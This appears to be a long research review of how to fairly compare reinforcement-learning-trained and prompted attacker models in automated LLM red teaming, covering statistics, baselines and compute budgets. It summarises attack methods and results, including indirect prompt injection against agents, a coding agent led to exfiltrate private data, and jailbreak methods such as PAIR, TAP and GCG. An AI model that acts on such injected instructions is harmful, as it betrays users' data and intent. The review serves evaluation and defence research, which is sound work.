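*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* shows how large the sampling error can be on a short list of goals. It scores each final attacker twice on the same 26 goals, using partly overlapping sets of attacks. One attacker's first attempt succeeded on 19 goals in one set and 22 in the other, for ASRs of 73% and 85%.

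Treating five attempts at each of 200 goals as 1,000 independent observations makes the error bars too narrow. So does treating goals that are close variants of each other as independent. On a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Padmakumar and colleagues' test on unfamiliar goals used 29,400 attack-writing instructions, but they built these from a much smaller set of goals, and the size of that set matters most for a claim about new goals.

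The usual formula for a 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also works badly on short lists. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when an attacker achieves every goal, because it gives an interval of zero width. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For 26 successes out of 26, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%.

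### A worked example with 200 goals

Suppose attacker A achieves 120 of 200 goals and attacker B achieves 100, which gives A a lead of 10 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 4.95 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±9.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points and barely excludes zero difference.

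But both attackers faced the same goals, and some goals are easy or hard for both. Suppose they both achieved 90 goals and both failed on 70, while A alone achieved 30 and B alone achieved 10. Only the 40 goals on which they differ tell the tester which attacker is better. With b = 30, c = 10 and n = 200, the paired standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √38 / 200 = 3.1 points

The margin is now ±6.0 points, and the interval runs from 4.0 to 16.0. If the attackers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about once in 450 experiments.

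The paired margin is smaller because the attackers' successes overlap. If their successes were unrelated, A would be expected to achieve about 60 goals that B missed, and B about 40 that A missed, and the paired margin would be ±9.7 again. Readers can't calculate the paired margin from the two totals, so a paper should publish each attacker's result for every goal. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models, which would suit a study with zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned attackers.

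Testers can also estimate beforehand how small a difference their experiment could detect. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, one answer per question is enough to detect a true difference of 13.2 points 80% of the time. Ten answers per question lower that to 7.5 points. These figures depend on assumptions about how difficult the questions are and how much the models agree on them, but studies with a few dozen goals can probably detect only large differences.

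### Variation between training runs

The intervals in the example cover how A's lead might change with other goals or attempts, but not how it might change with another training run. That is enough for a tester choosing between A and B as they are. But a claim that RL beats prompting is also about the attackers that other RL runs would have produced. A run with a different random seed could produce a stronger or weaker attacker, because the seed can change the order of the training data and the attacks sampled during training. If A came from a single run, testing it on more goals can't show how much the runs would differ.

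The three training runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* differed a lot early on. After eight updates to the attacker, ASR on the first attempt was 42%, 4% and 35%, so a researcher who stopped there after one run could have concluded that training worked well or that it hardly worked at all. By the end, the rates were 73%, 58% and 81%. With only 26 goals, sampling error could explain much of that final spread, but it is unlikely to explain why one early run had 11 successes and another had one. ASR@8 was 100% for all three final attackers, so it couldn't distinguish them. The paper acknowledges that its confidence intervals leave out variation between runs.

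Evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning suggests that the size of this variation is hard to guess:

- Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points.
- *MLToolBench* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.6 to 1.0 points across three RL runs of agents for machine-learning tasks.
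- In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a small language model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9.
- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on standard language tasks with five seeds. Its highest reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

Adding this variation to the worked example can change the conclusion. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the study averages R runs of the fine-tuned attacker, the standard error of its lead is roughly √(3.1² + σ²/R). With one run and σ = 1, the margin is ±6.4 points, hardly more than before. With one run and σ = 4.4, it is ±10.5 points, and the 10-point lead is no longer clearly different from zero. Averaging five runs with the same σ would reduce the margin to about ±7.2 points.

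This calculation assumes σ is known, but three runs give only a very rough estimate of it. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. The results may not be normally distributed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos thought the variation in their runs looked more like an occasional failure than even scatter. Padmakumar and colleagues similarly found that adding a diversity reward sometimes produced a better attacker but caused other runs to collapse. In such cases, individual results are more useful than an average with a standard deviation.

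RL researchers have complained about this for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) showed that single summary scores from a handful of runs could lead to different conclusions from a fuller analysis, and recommended reporting interval estimates. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) used 50 seeds for each algorithm and environment pair, and still found it hard to predict how many seeds a comparison needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for their own model, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

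Results also vary for prompted attackers, even though they have no training runs. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a training-free red-teaming search found between 0 and 16 problems depending on the seed. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers should report how success varies across an attack's settings, because testing one setting gives little information about an attack that has many. A fair study therefore repeats the prompted attacker too, with new seeds and more than one reasonable prompt.

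### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers save many checkpoints of an attacker during training and usually report the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test goals, that score will tend to be too high, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average, nearly half the lead in the worked example.

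Padmakumar and colleagues' 37.8% involves some selection of this kind. They trained attackers against three targets and used validation data to choose the best checkpoint for each. The checkpoint with the best validation score overall reached 29.4% on unfamiliar goals. Another of the three reached 37.8%, but only the test results showed that it was better. The lead over the zero-shot attacker is therefore 8.5 points for the checkpoint they would have chosen beforehand and 16.9 for the one that did best on the test. Some of the difference between the two checkpoints may be real, because the more successful attacker had trained against one of the two models used as test targets.

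Choosing a checkpoint on separate data is legitimate and can help. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, one agent's checkpoints that scored best on a proxy measure beat its final ones by 1.4 to 3.2 points on five other benchmarks. *MLToolBench* avoids the choice by scoring the final checkpoint of every run. A red-teaming study can use either method, as long as it settles the rule before anyone sees the test results. If it uses validation goals to choose among ten checkpoints, it should also use them to choose among ten versions of the prompted attacker's prompt. Otherwise, the fine-tuned attacker's lead will partly reflect the extra choice.

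## Which prompted baseline shows what fine-tuning itself adds?

A fine-tuned attacker usually differs from a zero-shot one both in its weights and in having learned from the target's replies and the judge's scores for them. To separate these effects, we need a prompted baseline that also learns from the target.

### Separating feedback from training

A two-by-two design treats feedback and weight updates as separate choices. Feedback here means replies or scores from the target under test.

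| | Frozen weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Zero-shot attacker; few-shot attacker with examples from people or from attacks on other models | Attacker fine-tuned on attacks from elsewhere |
| Feedback | Few-shot attacker with examples that worked on this target; attacker that revises its message after each reply; attacker with a prompt optimized on past results | Supervised attacker trained on successes against this target; RL attacker |

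The usual comparison runs diagonally, from the top left to the bottom right. Suppose a zero-shot attacker gets the discount code from the shop's chatbot 10% of the time, a frozen attacker with feedback 30%, an attacker fine-tuned without feedback 15%, and an RL attacker 45%. A paper that tests only the zero-shot and RL attackers will report a gain of 35 points, which is really the sum of two steps:

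45 − 10 = (30 − 10) + (45 − 30)

Feedback accounts for 20 points and the weight updates for the other 15. Without feedback, updating the weights adds only 5 points (15 − 10). The effect of the weight updates therefore depends on feedback, which statisticians call an interaction, and measuring it requires all four kinds of attacker. For a tester who can already query the target, the 15 points from the weight updates matter most, because the other 20 are available without training.

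In the 2022 DeepMind study, the supervised attacker beat the zero-shot attacker by 5.0 points, but the few-shot attacker, whose weights were frozen, beat it by 4.0. Padmakumar and colleagues report an increase from 20.9% to 37.8%, but this is also a diagonal comparison because their zero-shot attacker had a detailed instruction and no feedback.

The comparison also depends on when each attacker gets feedback. An RL attacker gets it during training, while a prompted attacker that revises its messages gets it during the test and usually starts over with each new goal. Even if both can query the target during the test, the RL attacker has far more experience. Giving the prompted attacker a record of earlier attempts, either as examples or as advice drawn from them, would match the two more closely.

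The tester then has to decide whose attempts go into the record. If both attackers learn from one shared record, the comparison shows how well each method uses the same information. If each attacker collects its own record with the same number of target calls, the comparison tests the complete methods, including how they collect attempts. Separate records suit RL better because an RL attacker learns from new attacks it writes during training. A frozen attacker's record has to fit in its prompt, so it may see only a few dozen examples at a time, while training can draw on all of them. A fair comparison should preserve this advantage of training.

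*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) compares fine-tuning on a few examples with putting examples in the prompt (in-context learning) for ordinary language tasks. The comparison is more complicated in red teaming, because a tester has to use calls to the target to find out which examples work.

### What else has to match

Both attackers should start from the same base model and have the same goals, tools and information about the target. Giving them an identical prompt can still favor an RL attacker, because it adapts to that prompt throughout training, whereas a frozen attacker might do much better with different wording. A study can therefore test the frozen attacker twice, once with the trained attacker's prompt to isolate the effect of the change in weights, and once with the best prompt found on validation goals, which is closer to what a tester would do in practice.

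If a few-shot attacker takes its examples from a pool of successful attacks, the fine-tuned attacker should train on the same pool. Srivastava and colleagues' supervised attacker went from 3.7% to 42.1% when they changed only the source of its training examples, so using different pools could easily outweigh the difference between fine-tuning and prompting. The fine-tuned attacker should also be allowed examples in its prompt at test time. After inspecting GPT-Red's output, Wallace and colleagues judged the model highly controllable when they gave it examples or general strategic guidance, so a trained attacker may benefit from good prompting too.

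Refusals can exaggerate how much fine-tuning improves the attacks. Many attackers start from models trained to refuse harmful requests, which can include requests to write an attack. Suppose a frozen attacker refuses 60% of its assignments and succeeds on 20% of the rest, for an ASR of 8%. If fine-tuning stops the refusals and the attacks still succeed 20% of the time, ASR rises to 20% even though the attacks are no better.

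The tester might get the same improvement from a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has no training to refuse harmful ones. Where such a model exists, both attackers should start from it. Otherwise the study should at least report how often each attacker refused. Dropping refusals from the calculation can mislead, because an attacker may refuse the most harmful goals, which may also be the hardest to achieve.

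The attackers should also get equal tuning effort, which they didn't in the 2022 study. A paper should report how many versions of each attacker its authors tried and how many target calls those trials used.

### An untrained attacker that almost always failed

Even with the same base model, the untrained attacker can be a poor baseline. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, built an attacker in two parts, both starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. One part chooses a strategy for the next message, and the other writes the message. The attacker has up to five turns of conversation with the target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and succeeds if any of the replies is harmful. Belaire and colleagues trained both parts, one part or neither, and tested each version on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

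| Parts trained | ASR@5 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.1% |
| Strategy only | 40.7% |
| Message writing only | 47.0% |
| Both | 75.2% |

All four versions can read the target's replies, so access to those replies doesn't explain the differences. In the table, training the message writer adds 44.9 points if the strategy part is untrained, but 34.5 points if it is trained.

The full attacker beats its untrained version by 73.1 points, but the untrained version's 2.1% is very low for an attacker with five turns. In the same setting, Belaire and colleagues measured 38.75% for PAIR, an established method in which a prompted model revises its message after each reply. The trained attacker beats PAIR by 36.5 points, half its lead over the untrained version. The comparison with PAIR is less controlled, because PAIR differs from the trained attacker in its whole design as well as its training. But it shows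 that prompted attackers can do far better on this task than the untrained baseline did.

Refusals might explain some of the gap between the two prompted attackers, since Llama 3 8B Instruct is safety-trained. The untrained attacker's two parts may also have worked badly together before training. In that case, some of the 73.1 points come from training fixing a weakness in the two-part design. An untrained version of the same system is the right baseline for showing that training worked, but a study also needs the best prompted attacker the same model can support to show that training was worth doing.

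### GPT-Red against GPT-5.5

OpenAI published the largest test of this question in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and compared it with a frozen GPT-5.5. They tested the frozen model with and without access to the target, so the study covers three of the four cells in the two-by-two design. The missing cell, an attacker trained without feedback, matters less to a tester who has access anyway.

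The scenarios came from a 2025 competition on indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants text in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Wallace and colleagues removed the competitors' attacks, had the models write new ones, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

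| Attacker | Weights | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | – | 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, one attack, no access to the target | Frozen | About the same as the humans |
| GPT-5.5 with access to the target | Frozen | Significantly higher |
| GPT-Red with access to the target | Updated | 84% of scenarios |

In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues reported success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for the humans, a gap of 71 points. Training can't account for that whole gap. Without access, frozen GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans, which would put it near 13%, and access then raised its success rate considerably. The effect of training is the difference between that higher rate and 84%. The announcement leaves GPT-5.5 out of this comparison, so people who read only the announcement could easily credit training with all 71 points.

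The comparison with humans is also the least controlled. The competitors wrote their attacks for a contest, whereas GPT-Red had purpose-built tools that let it write and edit files, run code and test draft attacks on the target. These tests could return the target's full sequence of actions, feedback from judge models and the probabilities the target assigned to its own words. Human attackers with the same tools might have done better. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

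An appendix compares the two models after equal numbers of calls to the tool that tests drafts, and GPT-Red still had the higher success rate. GPT-Red also tended to use the tool more, so without this comparison, its advantage could be explained by more attempts alone. Persistence may be a useful result of training, but a tester might get some of it from a frozen model by instructing it to use its whole budget or restarting it whenever it stops early.

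However, equal tool calls don't guarantee equal target calls. In some settings, GPT-Red can write a program that queries the target directly. In one example from the appendix, a single script makes 25 target calls by testing five versions of an attack five times each. If the attackers had this option in the equal-call comparison, the one that wrote more such scripts would have received more replies than its tool-call count would indicate.

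GPT-Red's remaining advantage could come from writing better attacks, using the tools more skilfully, or knowing more about how OpenAI's models fail, since it trained against a range of them up to and including GPT-5.5. It may also be more willing to attack, because GPT-5.5 is a production model with safety training, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.5 refused. Testing a helpful-only version of GPT-5.5 would have removed that doubt, and giving GPT-5.5 notes from earlier attacks would have shown how much of GPT-Red's knowledge could be put into a prompt.

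The comparison didn't match total computation either. GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as the RL stage of a recent production model, and the frozen attacker received nothing comparable. The results therefore show that a very large training run produced a stronger attacker than prompting the same model did, but not that training was the most efficient use of that computation.

### Ten tasks, three runs each

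In a second experiment, both models attacked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini. In each of ten tasks, all absent from GPT-Red's training, the attacker had to make the agent send out private data. Each attacker could choose which task to try next and carry lessons from one attempt to another, so even frozen GPT-5.5 could learn from experience during a run.

Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and compared the number of successful tasks with the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the attacker used. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red ended with more successes and used its tokens more efficiently.

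A single average would hide this pattern. The two attackers would look nearly equal on a test with mostly easy tasks, while GPT-Red would look far better on one with mostly hard tasks. Whether training is worthwhile for a particular target therefore depends on how difficult that target is for the frozen attacker, because training adds little if prompting already finds the weaknesses that matter.

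The experiment has only ten tasks, so a difference on the hard ones comes from a handful of goals. Even if two attackers were equally good, one of them would have all three of its runs beat all three of the other's in about one experiment in ten, so three runs can't give strong evidence by themselves. The three runs also used the same trained attacker, so they don't measure how much another training run would have differed. Since the comparison tracks the attackers' tokens, one attacker may have made more target calls than the other for the same number of tokens.

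GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cancelling another customer's order. This is evidence that its skills carry over to a real system, but we can't tell what training added without an attempt by frozen GPT-5.5 for comparison.

### Refining one attack or sampling many

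An attacker with access to the target gets more attempts as well as more information. To separate these effects, Wallace and colleagues had an internal helpful-only model, not fine-tuned for red teaming, attack a GPT-5-series model in two ways. In the independent version, it wrote N separate attacks without seeing any replies. In the sequential version, it could read each reply before writing the next attack. An attacker succeeded on a problem if at least one of its attacks made the target break an instruction from its developer.

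Both versions succeeded more often with more calls. When both had the same number of calls, the sequential version's advantage was clearest if that number was large. A tester who gives the frozen attacker only independent attempts will therefore underestimate what it can do and overestimate what fine-tuning adds.

The formula for ASR@K shows why refinement can matter so much. If p₁ is the chance that the first attempt works, and each later pₖ is the chance that attempt k works after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is

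1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

When attempts at one goal are independent, the chance of success, p, is the same for each attempt. If p is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. If reading the target's replies raises p by one percentage point after each attempt, from 5% to 14%, ten attempts give a 63% chance.

Refinement can also fail when an attacker settles on a poor idea and keeps making small changes to it. If its chance of success is 5% on the first attempt but 1% on each later one, ten attempts succeed only 13% of the time, compared with 40% if it starts afresh each time. A sensible prompted baseline might divide 100 target calls into five conversations of 20 calls or ten of 10, with the split chosen on validation goals. RL training can teach an attacker when to abandon an approach, so a frozen attacker that never restarts could lose only because it lacks a restart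 rule, which would take one line of code to add.

### Attacks on other targets

Training also changes which models an attacker is good at attacking. Wallace and colleagues found that training an attacker against a fixed defender mainly improved its success against that defender. The attacker did worse on models it hadn't trained against and was more likely to collapse into one type of attack. In self-play, where the defender learns too, later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones. Self-play with a single defender still often led to collapse, so Wallace and colleagues added a varied group of defenders.

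A study that trains and tests on the same target could report a large benefit from fine-tuning that mostly disappears on another model. The frozen attacker has not been trained on that target, although it can adapt during the test if it has access. Reporting results for at least one target outside the training set would show how much of the benefit carries over.

To check whether the attacker had learned to adapt, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to examine each opponent and tailor its attacks, instead of relying on one attack that worked everywhere.

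That is a reasonable interpretation, but the transfer test doesn't show that the tailoring came from training. A frozen attacker that reads the target's replies can tailor its attacks too, so running the same test with frozen GPT-5.5 as the attacker would help show whether training made a difference. An attack that worked once might also fail by chance on a second try against the same model, so failures on other models are stronger evidence of tailoring when the attack reliably works on its original target.

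In a separate test, Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against held-out GPT models, including earlier ones. The attacks worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. The target's age and robustness can thus change the success rate a great deal even when the attacker stays the same.

### Training the target to resist

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more robust, so the best attacker for that purpose is the one that produces the most useful training data. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender against a frozen prompted attacker, a frozen attacker with access to the defender, or an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

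This comparison is better controlled than the one between GPT-Red and the humans, because it includes frozen attackers with and without feedback, and the self-play attacker started from a helpful-only model. Self-play has an advantage here because, as the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, a trained attacker can move on to others and retain what it learns. A frozen attacker can adapt only within each attempt.

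The choice of benchmarks may have increased the measured benefit. Wallace and colleagues averaged robustness over direct prompt injection benchmarks, in which the attack arrives in the conversation itself. Of the six benchmarks they describe, four consist of attacks collected from trained attackers, one mixes attacks from trained and frozen attackers, and one comes from an earlier public dataset, TensorTrust. A defender that practised against a trained attacker has probably seen more attacks like those in the first group of four. Separate results for attacks from trained attackers, frozen attackers and people would show how far the benefit extends.

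The production model GPT-5.6 became much harder to break after OpenAI trained it partly on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red's success rate against it was below 4% in the competition scenarios, and GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition once Wallace and colleagues had corrected one grading error. Its robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89% on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on whole datasets and types of task held out of its training. These results show that the training worked, but they don't include a prompted baseline. Measuring GPT-Red's own contribution would require training a second GPT-5.6 in the same way on attacks from frozen GPT-5.5.

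### Optimizing the prompt instead of the weights

The GPT-Red experiments don't include a frozen attacker that has learned from a long record of earlier attacks. Prompt optimization is one way to make such an attacker. It uses the target's responses to improve the attacker's instructions, and the improved instructions carry over to later attacks much as updated weights do.

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, tested a version of this with GPT-4o as the attacker, the target and the judge. Their procedure had four steps:

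1. The attacker wrote 384 different attacks, and each one went to the target 50 times. This gave every attack its own success rate, in place of a single pass or fail.
2. A program found pairs of attacks with similar meanings but clearly different success rates.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as the optimizer, read these pairs and wrote ten possible additions to the attacker's prompt, meant to encourage attacks like the more successful one in each pair.
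4. Freenor and colleagues kept the addition that gave the highest average success rate.

The optimized attacker did better than the original, with no change to its weights. To test whether the repeated trials mattered, Freenor and colleagues also tried a variant that paired attacks by whether they succeeded on a single try. That variant also improved on the original prompt, but by less. A single try is a noisy measure because a weak attack sometimes works and a strong one sometimes fails, so some of the pairs would have given the optimizer misleading information.

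The better version had much more data, however. Sending 384 attacks 50 times each takes 19,200 target calls instead of 384. The experiment shows that extra information about each attack helps, but not that repeating attacks is the best use of a fixed number of calls. A tester could also use 19,200 calls to try that many different attacks once each, and might find more pairs worth learning from. Choosing among the ten additions takes further calls, and the winner's score will be somewhat too high unless the final test uses new attacks.

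Freenor and colleagues didn't include a fine-tuned attacker, so their results don't show whether prompt optimization would match RL. They also note that the method still needs testing on other targets. Their results do show that a frozen attacker can learn through prompt optimization, and that a single untuned prompt poorly represents what prompting can do.

Prompt optimization would be a useful baseline for an attacker like GPT-Red. The frozen model could start with the same instructions and tools as the RL attacker, use as many target calls to improve its prompt as the RL attacker uses in training, and then face the same new goals with the same access to the target. If the RL attacker still did better, that would be much stronger evidence that changing the weights helps than if it had beaten a zero-shot prompt.

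## How should budgets be matched when one attacker has to be trained?

Giving both attackers the same number of target calls in the test doesn't match their budgets if one has already used thousands in training. Two 2026 papers on prompt injection disagree about whether RL attackers are expensive. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its RL attacker needed 32,000 target calls for a whole evaluation, including training, while three prompted search methods needed between 74,460 and 194,140. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes RL red teaming as particularly costly for expensive frontier models. It estimates that a typical training run takes around 10,000 target calls, which can cost over $100 on GPT-5, and adds that the resulting attackers often transfer poorly to other targets.

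Both can be right, because training takes the same amount of compute however many test cases follow. Yin and colleagues used one training run for 1,700 test cases against the same target. A tester with fifty goals and a new target every month would have to retrain each month and would get little use out of each run.

### What to count

Prompted and fine-tuned attackers use mostly the same resources, but at different stages:

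| Cost | Prompted attacker | Fine-tuned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Attempts in the test, plus any earlier attempts that supplied examples or improved the prompt | The same, plus the replies needed for training |
| Attacker tokens | Often long prompts with examples and earlier replies | Often shorter prompts, but many attacks written during training |
| Judge calls | Picking examples, deciding when to stop | The same, plus a reward for each training attack |
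| Weight updates | None | Computation for every update |
| Tuning runs | Every version of the prompt that someone tried | Every training run, including the failures |
| Human effort | Writing instructions and templates | Designing rewards and training tasks |

The budgets can exclude the base model's original training if both attackers start from the same model. Judge calls count towards an attacker's budget when they influence what it does, for instance by supplying a reward or ending a search. The calls that produce the final scores are part of running the experiment, so they don't count towards either attacker's budget.

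Leaving out one row can change which method looks cheaper. The method in *Agent Against Agent* also has a training phase, in which a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, explores attack strategies. The paper reports that this phase cost about $20, compared with more than $100 for RL. But the $20 excludes the attacker's own tokens (78 million input and 1.6 million output), which a subscription covered. The paper values these at about $115, which brings the total to about $135. The RL figure is also incomplete, since it covers only calls to the target, not the computation for updating the attacker.

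Unequal budgets can favor one attack even when the rest of an experiment is standardized. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten target models with the same requests and judge, but kept each attack at the default settings from its own paper. This gives an advantage to attacks that make more attempts by default. Their software records the cost of each run, so a later analysis could compare the attacks at equal budgets.

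### Target calls as the main budget

He and colleagues argue for target calls in their Fair-ASR protocol, which gives every attack the same maximum number of calls, B, for each harmful request. The success rate, ASR@B, is then ASR@K with target calls as the attempts. An attack stops at its first success, so the protocol also reports the average number of calls used:

ATC_B = (1/n) Σ cᵢ(B)

Here n is the number of requests, and cᵢ(B) is the number of the call that first succeeded on request i, or B if none did. Suppose an attacker has up to 100 calls for each of three requests. It succeeds on the second call for the first request, on the tenth call for the second request, and never for the third request. Its ASR@100 is 67%, and its average is (2 + 10 + 100)/3, or about 37 calls.

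They give three reasons for choosing target calls. Every attack without access to the target's weights has to query the target, whereas only some use an attacker model or an extra judge. Access is also scarce, because companies limit how fast customers can send requests and may suspend accounts that send harmful ones. Calls to a commercial model are also easy to count, while outsiders can only guess how much computation each one takes.

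The second reason depends on who is testing. A company that red-teams its own model won't suspend its own account, so computation, staff time and money are more likely to limit its testing.

The reversal described earlier, in which a prompted search led a resampling method at 5 calls but trailed it at 100, came from a single target. The search method is called TAP and the resampling method Best-of-N. He and colleagues found the same pattern on another benchmark when they averaged success over five targets. PAIR, the prompted attacker that revises its message after each reply, also moved in the ranking:

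| Target calls allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR beats Best-of-N at 5 calls but trails it by 24 points at 100, so a paper could truthfully report either result. He and colleagues checked whether a few unusual requests were responsible for such patterns by redrawing the curves for two targets from 2,000 random resamples of the requests. The curves kept their broad shapes, although some methods were too close to rank at particular budgets. The resampling reused the same replies, so it doesn't show how much the curves would change if someone ran the attacks again.

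Even at the same budget, success rate and average number of calls can favour different methods. In the original single-target test, with up to 100 calls, Best-of-N eventually succeeded on more requests, but TAP used 16.2 calls on average compared with 27.4 for Best-of-N. TAP therefore found the easy failures with fewer calls.

Counting only target calls also leaves out work done before a message reaches the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ReNeLLM method reached 60% success with a single target call per request, but it averaged 17.5 calls to its attacker model because it may rewrite a message many times before sending it. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls per request to reach the same success rate, but averaged only 7.1 attacker calls. He and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately.

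Human work is easier to overlook when counting an attacker's budget. One handwritten template succeeded on 62% of requests on the first call against the same model, and stayed ahead of PAIR and Best-of-N for the first ten calls. Someone had to write that template, probably after many failed attempts. He and colleagues acknowledge that their count excludes this work, along with tokens and API prices.

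### Computation as the main budget

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure total computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a model performs. They borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where analysts rate a system by how much effort it takes to break. Counting queries treats every step of an attack as equal, even though one step may take far more computation than another.

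Their starting point is a standard approximation. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens, called a forward pass, takes about

2NL FLOPs

A backward pass, which computes how the output would change with the model's weights or inputs, takes about twice as much. For an attack that fills in ready-made templates, one step costs

2N_M L_gen + 2N_J L_J

where M stands for the target and J for the judge, L_gen is the length of the target's reply, and L_J is the length of the text the judge reads. PAIR also has to run its attacker model, A, which adds 2N_A L_A. A gradient-based attack called GCG needs the target's weights. At every step it computes gradients and runs the target on 128 candidate messages, adding about 131 × 2N_M L_opt, where L_opt is the length of each candidate.

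Ehghaghi and colleagues then measured how much computation each attack needed per request, on average, to reach 50% success. For the open model Qwen2.5 7B, in units of a trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs), they found:

| Attack | Computation for 50% success | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| PAIR | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

All three attacks had the same limit of ten steps, yet GCG needed about 18 times as much computation as the templates to reach a 50% success rate. PAIR had the highest success rate after ten steps, but the templates reached 50% with about 40% less computation than PAIR. A tester who wants a working attack with little computation might therefore choose a different attack from one who wants to break nearly every request.

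The exact ratios are uncertain because the paper's token counts and compute totals can't both be right. The paper says the judge reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens at each step, but an 8-billion-parameter judge reading 2,000 tokens would use 32 TFLOPs, more than the 22.8 reported for the whole template attack. GCG probably still uses the most computation, because its extra passes through the target require so much. At those lengths, the judge would use several times as much computation as the target uses to reply. He and colleagues leave judge calls out of both of their counts.

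Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to running time because FLOPs don't depend on the hardware or on how efficiently someone runs the model. FLOPs also measure gradient steps, attacker calls and judge calls on one scale, and a tester can multiply them by a suitable factor to get energy or money. Counting FLOPs works best for models on the tester's own machines. For a commercial model, money is the easier unit because the price per token is known and the FLOPs are not.

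He et al. object that a single total hides limits on particular resources. An attacker that uses its computation to rewrite one message may use as many FLOPs as one that sends fifty quick messages, but only the second is likely to lose its account. This is a good reason to report target calls alongside FLOPs, but it doesn't help a tester limited mainly by computation.

Adding up FLOPs can be misleading too, because the total can leave out work done before the attack is run. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), who also compared attacks by total FLOPs in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, acknowledge that a list of ready-made attacks copied from the internet would count as using no FLOPs. Two of the five attacks they tested start from ready-made text, which they say hides how much compute those attacks really required. One of the two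 had the best combination of success rate and FLOPs in their study, so its apparent efficiency may partly reflect work that someone else had already done. Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made text quickly becomes less useful, because developers are likely to patch newer models against it.

A fine-tuned attacker raises the same problem. If a study counts only the computation used in the test, it leaves out the computation used to train the attacker, just as it leaves out the computation used to produce the copied list. An RL attacker that has collapsed into one successful message is almost the same as a list with one entry, and the computation used to find that entry isn't counted because it happened during training.

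### Where training fits

Neither study in this dispute tested a fine-tuned attacker. The 11 attacks in the Fair-ASR study use fixed templates, random variations or models with unchanged weights, and the three in *Risk Under Pressure* are GCG, PAIR and templates. Both studies show why budgets matter, but they don't establish how to count training toward an attacker's budget.

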